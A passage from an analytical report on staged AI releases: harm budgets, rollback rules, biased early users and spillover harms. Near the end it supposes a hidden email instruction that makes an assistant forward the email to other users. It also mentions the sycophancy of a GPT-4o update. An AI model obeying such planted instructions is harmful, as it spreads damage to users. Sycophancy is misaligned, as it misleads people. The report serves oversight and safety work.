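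Li and colleagues divide the overall risk tolerance among the stages. If the chance of ruin at each stage is at most Δ, given no ruin at earlier stages, the chance of avoiding ruin through T stages is at least (1 − Δ)^T. With an overall tolerance of 5 percent and ten stages, each stage can have a risk of about 0.51 percent, since 0.9949^10 is about 0.95.

The algorithm estimates the loss by comparing users of the new version with a control group. It assumes that outcomes under each version vary normally around an unknown average, and repeats these steps:

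1. The company sets the tolerance for the next stage and decides how much of the budget may be gone by the end of it.
2. The algorithm uses all the results so far to estimate each version's average outcome, how uncertain that average is, and how much individual users differ.
3. It checks whether half of the next stage's users could get the new version within the stage's limits. If so, it assigns half.
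4. If not, it calculates the largest group that would stay within the limits. If no group would, nobody in that stage gets the new version.
5. The company runs the stage, and the algorithm updates its estimates.

For the first stage, the limit on the group size m is:

m × a + z × √(m² × s² + m × v) ≤ budget

Here a is the expected loss per user, s is the uncertainty about that average, and v measures the variation between individual users. The first term is the expected total loss, and the second is a safety margin that grows as the stage's tolerance shrinks. Rearranging and squaring gives a quadratic equation for m, so the algorithm doesn't need to simulate thousands of possible rollouts. Later stages use the same approach but include the estimated losses from earlier stages.

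The 50 percent ceiling exists because an even split gives the most precise comparison. At 100 percent, no users of the old version remain for comparison. A company that worries about delayed harm may therefore want to keep a few percent of users, chosen at random, on the old version for longer.

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 ten-stage releases for each of several kinds of data. With a 5 percent tolerance, the budget ran out in about 1.2 percent of releases, even when outcomes were yes-or-no or included more extreme values than the algorithm assumed. The method was therefore cautious in these conditions.

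The algorithm failed to control the risk when the new version got steadily worse from stage to stage. It predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it kept assigning users based on results that were better than the next stage would produce. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, whose harm may grow as attackers learn to exploit them or as users trust them with more important tasks.

In a simulation where the new version was harmful at first but improved, as might happen if engineers fixed problems during the release, a small budget could run out before the release reached 50 percent. Saving some of the budget for later stages let the release expand faster once the effect turned positive.

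The researchers also used data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, but simulated individual outcomes because the real ones were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the percentages without an explicit budget, yet their schedule was close to one the algorithm produced with a 1 percent tolerance and most of the budget held back at first. The new feature did at least as well as the old one at every stage, so this comparison shows how quickly the algorithm expands a good release but doesn't test whether it limits the harm from a bad one.

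### Why first stages are often small

Suppose the company in the running example sets a harm budget of 330,000 units for a stage, the equivalent of 660 serious harms, and accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. The company believes that the average loss per user is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so the average loss has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 units. The largest group it can release to is therefore 330,000/3.29, or about 100,000 users, which is 1 percent of the total.

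If the first stage reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and the estimate stays at 0, the company can release to ten times as many people, or about 1 million. If both stages had to share the 5 percent tolerance, as in Li and colleagues' method, the first could reach about 84,000 people and the second about 840,000. Differences between individual users hardly matter because they average out in groups this large.

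This calculation requires probabilities, which the company in the running example could not justify. If it trusts only its range of possible effects, it can instead set the share by dividing the budget by the worst possible loss. The table compares this share with the minimax regret share for year-long stages.

| Possible effect per user per year | Minimax regret share | Largest share certain to stay within the budget |
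|---|---|---|
| −4 to +1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| −1 to +1 | 50% | 3.3% |
| −0.25 to +1 | 80% | 13.2% |

The two rules differ so much because a harm budget counts only the harm a release causes, while minimax regret also counts the benefits that users miss. Under minimax regret, a first stage of 2 million users could cause up to 8 million units of harm a year, 24 times the budget. However, the budget of 330,000 can't be derived mathematically, and a company can justify almost any first stage by choosing a budget that fits it.

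Being able to raise the percentage as evidence arrives reduces the benefits missed by starting small, but it does not remove this disagreement. Suppose a month of results from either 1 or 20 percent of users would settle the question. Starting with 1 percent instead of 20 would then miss at most about 160,000 units of benefit and could avoid about 630,000 units of harm. The minimax-regret choice would still be 20 percent, because its largest regret during that month is smaller. But a company that considers it worse to cause harm than to delay a benefit can start with 1 percent and miss only a modest amount of benefit, since the delay is short. If the evidence takes two years to arrive, users could miss up to 3.8 million units of benefit.

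### When harm is slow to appear

Developers commonly allow very little time to observe a change to a language model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5 to 10 percent of traffic, watching errors, speed and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if results get worse. Two days is enough time to catch broken software or a sudden rise in complaints, but not harm that develops slowly.

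Suppose the 1 percent worst case in the running example has two parts. Up to 0.6 percent of users a year could suffer harms that show up within a month, and up to 0.4 percent could suffer harms that take six months to appear. If the first month nearly rules out the fast harms, the worst case rises from −4 to −1 and the minimax regret share rises to 50 percent. The share then stays at 50 percent until the sixth month, however many users the company adds.

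The rule therefore adds 3 million users before anyone can know whether the slow harms exist. In the worst case, 20,000 people a year would suffer serious harm at a 50 percent release, compared with 8,000 at 20 percent. A company that puts more weight on harm than on missed benefits could stay at 20 percent until the first users have had the assistant for six months. The other 3 million users would then miss up to 1 unit of benefit each per year, or about 1.25 million units over the five months.

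Drug regulators face the same choice on a longer timescale. In the United States, only trial volunteers receive a new drug before approval, and any patient may receive it afterward, even though approval often relies on short-term measurements. Manski proposes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead let the manufacturer sell a limited quantity while longer trials continue. The licence would last a fixed time, perhaps a year. At each renewal, an expert board would update the best and worst cases, and the agency would recalculate the quantity.

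The FDA lets some drugs onto the market before trials are complete. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, analyse a version of this policy in which the regulator can also limit the scale of release, for example to certain groups of patients. In their model, early sales help persuade a manufacturer to pay for the final trials. A limited release can be worthwhile even if the regulator expects the drug to be of low value, because the manufacturer might not run the trials otherwise.

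A provisional release can become permanent without good evidence, as has happened with cancer drugs. Of 46 uses that received final approval after a conditional one, 9 had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. An expiry date guards against this, because the release then shrinks or ends unless someone produces the evidence to renew it.

### Stopping and rolling back

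A stopping rule is most useful if the company writes it down before the stage starts, when nobody knows which decision it will lead to. In the running example, if 100,000 users have the new assistant for a month and harms occur evenly over the year, the break-even rate of 1 serious harm per 500 users a year would mean about 17 cases in that month.

The company could widen access if it finds 9 cases or fewer, withdraw the assistant if it finds 25 or more, and keep access at its current level for any number in between. With 95 percent confidence, 9 cases would show that the rate is below the break-even point, and 25 would show that it is above. These limits assume that the company finds every case and makes one decision at the end of the month. If it checks every day, it needs the stricter limits of a sequential test. A company that wants to avoid harm could also withdraw the assistant at,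 say, 17 cases, without waiting for strong evidence.

Someone must also have the power to act on the rule. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that each trial stage name a condition for stopping and a person or system with the authority to stop it. The proposal covers agents that modify their own prompts, memory or tools. These agents must not change themselves during the trial, because the company would then be watching a different system from the one it tested.

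Rolling back restores the old system but does not undo what the new one did. If an agent has sent emails, made payments or deleted a customer's records, the company needs separate procedures to repair the damage, some of which may be irreparable. Lonkar recommends identifying such actions before the trial and controlling them more strictly. He also recommends rehearsing the rollback, because restoring the old system can be difficult if the new one has changed stored data.

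A series of small updates can cause a large decline even if each passes its test. If every update may be up to 1 percent worse than the last, ten updates could make the system about 10 percent worse. Lonkar proposes comparing each new version with a fixed reference version, and testing any replacement of that reference against its predecessor.

He also simulated a grader that scores updates too highly. When the bias was large enough, a rule that relied on the grader alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. A rule that first checked the grader against a more reliable measure accepted no harmful updates, but it was slower to recognise good ones, accepting only 53 to 76 percent of them with 5,000 samples per test. The experiment shows why measurement quality can matter more than the exact percentage at each stage, although it did not involve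 a real agent.

Companies still decide largely by habit how sensitive a rollback rule should be. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little formal attention to staged releases of models when the incoming data keeps changing. A company may retrain a model because users have started asking different questions, then test it while the questions are still changing, so a bad result could come from the new model or from the new questions. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as variables to test.

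Companies can also roll back part of a system. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how the developers of a conversational assistant first ran the new version on requests without showing users its answers. They then gave it a small share of traffic, ready to return to the old system immediately if it failed, and expanded by region and language. Because they logged each component separately, they could roll back only the one that had caused a problem. Expanding by region makes it easier to respond to local problems, but regions differ in other ways, so comparing the old and new versions is less reliable than with a random share of traffic.

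### Widening tasks or permissions first

A percentage rollout gives every stage the same mixture of easy and hard requests. The blog post *Your AI Feature Ramp Is Rolling Out on the Wrong Axis* argues that percentage rollouts are therefore a poor way to release AI agents. It describes a team that expanded an agent from 1 to 50 percent of users over four weeks while the agent's average quality stayed the same. The team then discovered that a customer whose work involved six tools had been getting corrupted results since the 10 percent stage.

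The post proposes limiting the difficulty of the tasks instead. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a seven-step task correctly only about 70 percent of the time (0.95^7). Under the suggested schedule, all users get the agent at once, but it can make only one tool call per task for the first two days, three for the next three days, and five for the next five days, after which there is no limit.

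The evidence for this schedule is anecdotal, and the post goes too far in claiming that teams learn nothing from raising the percentage. A stage with 50 percent of users contains 50 times as many hard tasks as one with 1 percent, so rare failures are more likely to appear. The schedule also has no small first group, so a fault in simple conversations, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, would reach everyone on the first day.

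Measuring hard tasks separately can reveal a rise in failures with fewer requests. Suppose that 5 percent of requests are hard, and that the new assistant fails on 20 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for the old one. Both fail on 1 percent of easy requests. The overall failure rate rises only from 1.45 to 1.95 percent, and detecting that with 80 percent power takes about 10,500 requests for each assistant. Detecting the difference on hard requests alone takes about 200 hard requests for each assistant, which a random sample of about 4,000 requests per assistant would include.

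Limiting what a system can do also reduces the harm per user, so the same harm budget covers more people. If a version of the new assistant that could not act on users' accounts had a worst case of −0.1 units per user instead of −4, the budget of 330,000 units would allow 3.3 million users instead of 82,500. Lonkar similarly suggests that limiting release to a small share of traffic may be enough protection for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that can change records may first need to run without real effects or with human approval for each action.

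*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft has widened the authority of agents in this way as they diagnose and repair faults in its cloud network. At the lowest level, the agents only advise, and at the next they act after a person approves. They then act alone and a person reviews the results afterwards, and later they handle approved types of fault without human involvement. At the highest level, an agent can also refine its own procedures.

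To be promoted, the agents must meet the threshold on every measure for a minimum period. The measures are how often they succeed, how quickly they finish, how often they act unnecessarily, and how often people overrule them or the system reverses their actions. If failures for one type of fault rise too far, the agents automatically lose authority for that type. A general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice.

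After several months, the agents resolved more than 90 percent of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers. Malik does not give the promotion thresholds or the number of faults at each level, so other companies cannot tell how much evidence was enough.

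Several 2026 proposals also make it easier for an agent to lose authority than to gain it. *Soei* (2026) defines five levels for programming agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a waiting period between changes in authority so that an agent near a threshold does not repeatedly cross it.

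In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require both good results and a person's explicit approval before an agent gains authority over a skill, but let the system withdraw that authority without asking. They measure results by how often people correct the agent's work. A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that its reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and more weeks of the same data would not distinguish between the two. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

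Success with limited permissions may also be weak evidence of how a system will behave with broader ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* warns that evidence of good analysis is not evidence that an agent can safely act alone, and that results from an isolated test environment do not automatically apply elsewhere. In the running example, a year of safe financial advice would not rule out serious harm if the assistant could make payments. The company would have to set a new worst case for payments and could again start with a small random share of users, even if everyone already had the rest of the assistant.

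## What can early users show if they were not chosen at random?

The rule of three gives a bound for all users only if the first users are a random sample of them. A company that starts with volunteers, subscribers or vetted partners, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2026, learns the harm rate among those people. To predict the effect of a full release, it has to make assumptions about everyone else.

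### How early users differ from later ones

Skilled early users can make a system look safer than it is. A programmer who volunteers to test a new assistant will probably catch a wrong answer that a beginner would act on. But volunteers may also use the product more, which gives it more chances to harm them.

Suppose subscribers have five times as many conversations as free users, and half the risk of harm in each one. Over a year, a subscriber then has 2.5 times a free user's risk. A company that used subscribers' results to predict free users' risk would overestimate it if it assumed the same risk per person, and underestimate it by half if it assumed the same risk per conversation.

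Early users may be more or less vulnerable to harm than later ones, which can bias the measured harm rate in either direction. If a company gives a health assistant to doctors first, few early users will rely on it for their own treatment. If anyone can sign up, people who can't get a medical appointment may be the first to do so. Vetted partners also have little reason to misuse a system, while an open waiting list may attract attackers early. Reporting rates can differ too, because people who join a test to find faults probably report more of them.

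Software companies have long known that test users are unusual. Mozilla's *What does our Beta Population Look Like?* (2010) reports a survey of people using a test version of the Firefox 4 browser. About 95 percent of the roughly 30,000 respondents were male. Only 7 percent of the test users answered, so the respondents had volunteered twice, first to test the browser and then to take the survey. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier work showing that companies need to adjust predictions based on test users, because people use the finished product in different ways and settings.

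A percentage rollout can have a milder form of this problem. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users. Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the length of a test only halves this bias.

In one simulation of a 14-day test, the usual estimate was about 7 percent too high. A correction based on how the estimate changed when each day was left out in turn removed almost all of the error. The correction worked less well when the new feature had a temporary novelty effect. A company can avoid the problem by drawing its sample from a list of all accounts, including those of people who never log in.

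### The worst-case range

A selected group still provides some information about the whole population. Manski points out that if researchers know what fraction of the population they studied, they can treat the whole as a mixture of studied and unstudied people. Suppose a company exposes a share s of its users, and a share h of those suffer a harm. If nobody else would be harmed, the harm rate at full release is sh. If everyone else would be, it is sh + (1 − s). The true rate must lie between these values:

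sh ≤ harm rate at full release ≤ sh + (1 − s)

In the running example, which uses illustrative numbers, suppose that 100,000 hand-picked users (s = 1 percent of all users) have the new assistant for a year and 100 of them suffer a serious harm (h = 0.1 percent). The harm rate at full release could then be anywhere from 0.001 to about 99 percent. If the selected group grew to 20 percent of users with the same harm rate, the range would still be 0.02 to about 80 percent.

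A harm rate of 99 percent is implausible, but the company can rule it out only by making an assumption, such as that other users would be harmed at most k times as often as the first group. If the first group is a share s of all users and has a harm rate of h, the overall harm rate is then at most sh + (1 − s)kh. The table shows how much this bound depends on k.

| Largest assumed risk for other users | Highest harm rate at full release | Most people harmed, out of 10 million |
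|---|---|---|
| Same as the early group | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 2 times as high | 0.199% | 19,900 |
| 5 times as high | 0.496% | 49,600 |
| 10 times as high | 0.991% | 99,100 |
| No assumption | 99.001% | 9,900,100 |

The break-even rate is 0.2 percent a year, so the company can justify a full release if it is confident that other users face at most twice the early group's risk. If it can only defend a limit of ten times the early group's risk, the worst case is almost the same as the 1 percent it feared before the stage began, so the minimax regret share stays at about 20 percent.

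If the 100,000 users had been a random sample, 100 cases would have put the harm rate between about 0.08 and 0.12 percent with 95 percent confidence, which would have been enough to justify a full release. The company could have learned far more from the same number of harmed users by choosing the group differently.

A company could base k on an earlier product by comparing the harm rate among that product's selected users with the rate after everyone got it. The value is still an assumption about the new product, but people outside the company can check the figures behind it.

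### Reweighting by known traits

A company can also adjust its results for the user traits it has measured. It estimates the harm rate for each group of users with the same traits, then averages the rates, weighting each by that group's share of the whole population.

In the running example, suppose that 80 percent of the early group are professionals, of whom 0.05 percent suffer a serious harm, and 20 percent are casual users, of whom 0.3 percent do. The group's overall rate is 0.1 percent. Among all 10 million users, the proportions are reversed, with 20 percent professionals and 80 percent casual users. The reweighted rate is:

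0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.25%

The adjusted rate is above the break-even rate, so the adjustment changes the decision. It also makes the estimate less precise than the size of the group suggests, because most of the estimate now depends on only 20,000 casual users.

Reweighting fails if early users have different risks from other people with the same measured traits. For example, the casual users in the early group may all be paying subscribers. If they have more savings than other casual users, a bad investment tip may hurt them less. Suppose casual users without a subscription would be harmed twice as often, at 0.6 percent. The rate at full release would then be about 0.49 percent, nearly double the reweighted estimate. Adding more subscribers to the early group would not reveal the error. No weighting can account for a group missing from the early stage, such as children.

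The company also needs to know the traits of people outside the early group. Mozilla asked Firefox users to share data on the browser's performance, and fewer than 3 percent agreed. Mozilla noted that the resulting bias is hard to measure without information about those who declined. Firefox sent Mozilla a few basic facts, such as the operating system and the time it took to restore a session, but these would not capture every difference that matters.

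Gechter (2015) proposes a way to allow for unmeasured differences. He compares people with the same measured traits and treatment in different settings. If their outcomes differ, some unmeasured factor must also differ, so he widens the range of possible effects.

An AI company could make a similar comparison using its old assistant, which both subscribers and free users already have. If free users suffer more harm from it than subscribers with the same traits, the company should not trust a reweighted estimate of harm from the new assistant. Finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the new assistant might cause harm in other ways.

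### When people choose whether to use the system

Even a perfect experiment on a random sample may not predict the effect of an optional feature. Manski (1993) calls this the mixing problem. In his Perry Preschool example, 67 percent of children who attended preschool graduated, compared with 49 percent of those who did not. *What Do Controlled Experiments Reveal about Outcomes When Treatments Vary?* calculates how much different assumptions narrow the range of possible graduation rates.

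| Assumption | Possible graduation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16–100% |
| Preschool never makes a child worse off | 49–67% |
| Enrolment is unrelated to how a child would respond | 49–67% |
| A child's result with preschool is statistically independent of the result without it | 33–83% |
| Every child gets whichever option is better for that child | 67–100% |
| 90 percent of children attend | 57–77% |
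| 50 percent attend | 17–99% |
| 10 percent attend | 39–59% |

Knowing the enrolment rate helps most when the rate is close to zero or 100 percent, because parents' choices then affect fewer children. Knowing it hardly helps at all when the rate is 50 percent.

The same mathematics is simpler for rare harms. If the new system would harm a fraction *a* of people and the old one a fraction *b*, and *a* + *b* is less than 1, letting people choose between the systems can produce any harm rate from zero to *a* + *b*.

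Suppose an experiment shows that 0.2 percent of users suffer a financial harm with the new assistant and 0.1 percent with the old one. Among 10 million users, the new assistant would harm 20,000 people if everyone used it, and the old one would harm 10,000. If these are different people and users choose their own assistant, the total harmed could be anywhere from zero, if each of them picks the assistant that is safe for them, to 30,000, if each picks the one that harms them. If the company knew that the new assistant harmed everyone the old one did, plus some others, the total would be between 10,000 and 20,000.

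Low take-up provides less protection here than in the preschool example. If only 10 percent of users turn on the new assistant, those 1 million people could include all 20,000 people it would harm. The harm rate among users would then be 2 percent, ten times the rate in the experiment. This extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible for a feature that gives advice on debt, since people in financial trouble have the most reason to try it.

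Suppose a company studies people who turned on an optional feature, then makes the feature standard for everyone. It doesn't know how the feature will affect the people who declined it, and they may have had good reasons to decline. Economists call this the selection problem.

The company can avoid the mixing problem by testing the policy it intends to adopt. Manski notes that predicting the outcome is straightforward if researchers can put the policy into effect and observe what happens. To test a menu option, the company could show it to 100,000 random users and compare all of them, including those who ignore it, with users who never see it. The result would reflect people's choices about whether to use the option, although those choices could change once the feature is well known or the company advertises it.

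### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla chose early users of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, partly because they were low-risk. The software could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets, but the driver had to watch it constantly and intervene when necessary. Roughly 2,000 people had it at first, mostly employees and devoted owners, according to Carscoops (2021).

In October 2021, Tesla began admitting more drivers based on their "demonstrated driver safety and attentiveness" (Tesla, *Q3 2021 Update*, 2021), which it measured with a Safety Score from 0 to 100. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned to start with about 1,000 owners who had perfect scores, wait several days, and then gradually add owners with scores of 99 and below, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021).

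Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives the formula for scoring drivers. Drivers lost points for collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely and ignoring repeated warnings to pay attention while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla used these five measures to predict collisions per million miles. A score of 100 corresponds to 0.68 predicted collisions and a score of 80 to 1.57, or 2.3 times as many. Tesla expected most drivers to score at least 80.

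Choosing careful drivers is a sensible way to limit harm while the software is new, but it makes the early crash rate a poor guide to later ones. Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors that real collision rates differed several-fold between the top tier of scores and lower ones (Statementdog, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2021 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2021). Any forecast for later users would have to allow for at least that much difference.

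Kirkhorn also said that customers who used the Safety Score, with almost 150,000 cars among them, were 30 percent less likely to crash than those who didn't. He took this as a sign that the score made people drive more safely. But many of these drivers had signed up in the hope of getting FSD Beta, and they may have been more careful to begin with. They also had a reason to drive unusually well until Tesla admitted them, and could relax afterwards.

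The score may also not have measured the most relevant skill, which was noticing and correcting FSD Beta's mistakes. Four of its five measures assessed how people drove by themselves, and someone who brakes gently is not necessarily good at supervising software.

By the end of 2022, Tesla had released FSD Beta to about 400,000 customers, nearly everyone in the United States and Canada who had bought it, according to Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* (2023). In February 2023, it recalled 362,758 vehicles to update the software. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla listed four situations in which the software could break traffic laws or customs, such as driving straight from a turn-only lane. The report describes an increased risk of a collision "if the driver does not intervene".

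Careful early users can hide a danger by correcting the software's mistakes. Suppose driving software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and each mistake the driver fails to correct causes a crash. Drivers who miss 1 mistake in 10,000 would crash once every 10 million miles, while drivers who miss 1 in 1,000 would crash once every million, even though the software is equally bad in both cases. A developer can reduce this bias by counting the software's mistakes, including those that users correct.

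NHTSA found the problem in its own tests (Michigan Public, 2023) and asked Tesla for a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. Tesla knew of 18 possibly related warranty claims and no injuries or deaths. The recall report shows that a regulator could still identify safety defects after more than a year of gradual expansion. It is not evidence that less careful drivers came to more harm, because it does not compare crash rates at different Safety Scores.

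### Later groups and shared accounts

Lowering an entry requirement in steps can give some evidence about the people still waiting. If drivers with scores of 95 crash more often than those with 100, and those with 90 more often still, a developer can estimate the crash rate at 80 by continuing the trend. This is safer than assuming that everyone resembles the first group, but the trend may not hold when the next users differ in some new way. For example, free users may never have asked for the new assistant, while every earlier group had applied for it.

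A company should therefore report harm separately for each group that joins. Suppose that the first 100,000 users have a harm rate of 0.05 percent and the next 900,000 have a rate of 0.15 percent. The rate has tripled, and another increase of that size would take it to 0.45 percent in the next group. The combined rate of 0.14 percent doesn't show this increase, and because it is below break-even in the running example, it could lead the company to release the assistant to the other 9 million. The increase could come from a change in the software rather than a difference between the groups, since companies often update a system between stages. The company can test for this by checking whether harm also rose among the first users.

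Selection also works less well when people share access. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes later scores as specific to the vehicle, not the driver. If access depends on such a score, a careful owner can qualify a car that a less careful relative also drives. Similarly, a child may use a parent's AI subscription, and a vetted company may build the model into a service with thousands of customers.

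Suppose the running example's 100,000 selected account holders let another 30,000 people use the new assistant. If the account holders suffer 30 of the 100 serious harms and the others suffer 70, the rates are 0.03 percent and about 0.23 percent, respectively. The company sees only 100 harms among 100,000 accounts. With separate figures, it would have an early warning about people it did not select. It could get these figures by asking users who else has access and requiring business customers to report how many people they serve.

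### Adding a random sample

Mozilla surveyed its Firefox 4 testers partly to find out which kinds of users were missing, so that it could recruit them. This helps with known gaps, but the company has to guess which traits matter. A random sample includes people with unmeasured traits in about the same proportions as the full user base.

The sample can be much smaller than the selected group. In the running example, suppose the company adds 10,000 people drawn at random from the 9.9 million who do not have the new assistant, and 10 of them suffer a serious harm within a year. With 95 percent confidence, the rate at full release is then between about 0.05 and 0.18 percent. The whole range is below the break-even rate of 0.2 percent, so the company can widen access without assuming anything about how the selected users compare with everyone else. If 30 suffered a serious harm instead, the whole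 range would be above break-even.

The selected users are still useful because experts can describe faults in more detail than most people. The company can also compare the selected users' harm rate with the random sample's to estimate k more accurately for its next product. In the worst case, where the harm rate is 1 percent, adding the random sample would lead to about 100 serious harms among its 10,000 people.

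The sample stays random only if the people drawn take part. If 30 percent decline and the feature will be optional, the company can count them as part of the result, since they could also decline after launch. If the new assistant will replace the old one, the company needs to know how it would affect the people who declined. Without further assumptions, the upper bound on the harm rate then rises by about 30 percentage points.

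Random samples are also poorly suited to measuring deliberate misuse. If 1 user in 100,000 would use a model to attack computer systems, a random group of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Finding no attacks would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and a single attacker in the group could do serious damage. A developer has to rely more on hired testers who try to break the safeguards, and on withholding the most dangerous functions from the random group.

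## What if harm depends on how many people have the system?

A company can scale up the result of a small stage only if each person's outcome does not depend on how many others have the system. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on whether others have the system, and they call the resulting effect a spillover. Vaccines are the standard example, because a vaccinated person is also less likely to infect their neighbours. The running example has so far assumed no interference, but many possible harms from AI involve it.

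### A harm that grows faster than the release

Suppose the company's new assistant helps criminals write convincing scams. In this illustration, the number of people who lose money each year, in thousands, is:

H(p) = 10p + 200p²

Here p is the share of the company's 10 million users who have the assistant. The first term counts scams that would succeed at any scale. The second term grows with the square of p because each extra scam takes up bank fraud teams' time, which makes other scams more likely to succeed.

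At 1 percent, H is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, or 120 victims a year. Multiplying by 100 gives a forecast of 12,000 victims at full release, but the true figure is 210,000. The forecast is too low because the second term grows 10,000-fold rather than 100-fold, from 0.02 at 1 percent to 200 at 100 percent.

A second stage at 5 percent produces 1,000 victims. It has five times as many users as the first stage but more than eight times as many victims, so the harm cannot be proportional to the number of users. The two stages are also enough to find both coefficients. Dividing H by p gives 12 at the 1 percent stage and 20 at the 5 percent stage. This ratio rises by 8 as p rises by 0.04, so the coefficient of p² is 8 / 0.04 = 200, and the coefficient of p is 12 − 200 × 0.01 = 10.

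This works only if the curve really is quadratic. The table shows three curves that agree at both stages.

| Annual harm in thousands | Victims at 1% | Victims at 5% | Victims at 20% | Victims at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.95p + 206p² − 100p³ | 120 | 1,000 | 9,400 | 116,000 |
| 10p + 200p² | 120 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 210,000 |
| 10.5p + 140p² + 1,000p³ | 120 | 1,000 | 15,700 | 1,150,000 |

A third stage at 20 percent would show whether harm follows the steepest curve. It would barely distinguish the other two curves, although one leads to almost twice as many victims as the other.

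Chance adds more uncertainty. If each stage lasts a year and the company counts every victim, the quadratic forecast has a 95 percent range of about 150,000 to 270,000. If each stage lasts a month, the company sees only about 10 victims in the first stage and 83 in the second, and the range widens to about 4,000 to 416,000.

### How harms scale

Some external harms are proportional to the number of users. If an assistant invents a damaging claim about a stranger once in every million conversations, ten times as many conversations will produce about ten times as many false claims. The company can estimate the harm from a wider release by scaling up the figure from a smaller one, if it has some way to learn about harm to people who are not its customers.

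Other harms depend on how much of a market or medium the system fills. A few machine-written product reviews mislead a few shoppers, but when most reviews are machine-written, shoppers can no longer rely on the honest ones either. Everyone then loses a source of information that a small stage left intact. Benefits can also shrink as use spreads, since a tool that helps one job applicant stand out cannot help all of them stand out.

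Harm can also pass from one user to another. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the new assistant forward that email to 10 random users, and the old assistant ignores it. If a share p of users have the new assistant, each affected user passes the harm to 10p others on average. Below 10 percent, an outbreak that starts with one user affects 1/(1 − 10p) users on average, which is 1.1 at a 1 percent release and 2 at 5 percent. Above 10 percent, each affected user passes the harm to more than one other on average, and an outbreak can spread through much of the user base, even though outbreaks at the 1 and 5 percent stages would have stayed small.

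All copies of a model share the same weights, so they can fail together. If an event that makes every copy fail happens on 1 day in 1,000, a 30-day stage has a 3 percent chance of including such a day, whether the system has 1,000 users or 1 million. The rule of three does not apply to the number of users here, because the copies do not fail independently. The damage may also grow faster than the number of users. If 1 percent of pharmacies lose their ordering system for a day, patients can go to another pharmacy, but not if every pharmacy loses it.

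A single user can cause some harms. If 1 user in 100,000 would use the assistant for a devastating attack, the chance that at least one such person has access is about 1 percent with 1,000 randomly chosen users, 63 percent with 100,000, and nearly 100 percent with 1 million. Most of the danger would therefore be present by the time a rollout reaches 1 percent of this company's users.

### When the control group is affected too

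If the new system also harms users who do not have it, comparing users with and without it does not reveal that harm. In the fraud example, scammers target people regardless of which assistant they use, so both groups lose money at the same rate. The measured difference is zero at every stage, even at the 50 percent stage, when the assistant causes 55,000 fraud cases a year.

In a market, the comparison can be misleading. Suppose 10 percent of job applicants get an interview, the number of interviews is fixed, and applicants with the new assistant are twice as likely to get one as applicants without it.

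| Share with the assistant | Interview rate with it | Interview rate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 9.9% | 9.9 points |
| 25% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 8.0 points |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| 100% | 10.0% | – | – |

A full release would leave the average chance unchanged, even though results from the 1 percent stage suggest that it would nearly double everyone's chances. At the 50 percent stage, half of the measured difference between people with and without the assistant is a loss to those without it.

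LinkedIn has seen this pattern in real data. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature that gave advertisers better information for targeting the site's members. When few members had the feature, advertisers could find them more easily, and those members saw more adverts than the control group. Advertisers' total budgets hardly grew, so the difference shrank as more members got the feature. On a social network, the difference often grows instead as a feature reaches more people, for example when it encourages them to comment and their friends reply.

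Ignoring interference can reverse a decision. Tan, Bayati and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility*, analysed two field experiments in which only some participants were eligible for a change. In one of them, correcting for interference changed the sign of the company's main decision metric. The paper also defines a separate effect on participants who can never get the change. Its example is a ride-hailing app that displays economy cars more prominently. Drivers of premium cars may lose customers, or gain some who distrust the promotion, and a test that looks only at economy cars would miss both effects. Similarly, an AI company that looks only at its users would miss effects on people who never use its products.

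### What happens to the decision rules

The rules for choosing a release share were based on the assumption that giving the system to 20 percent of users does 20 percent of the good or harm of a full release. To see what changes without that assumption, suppose that in the fraud example each user of the new assistant gains 1 unit a year and each fraud harms the victim by 100 units.

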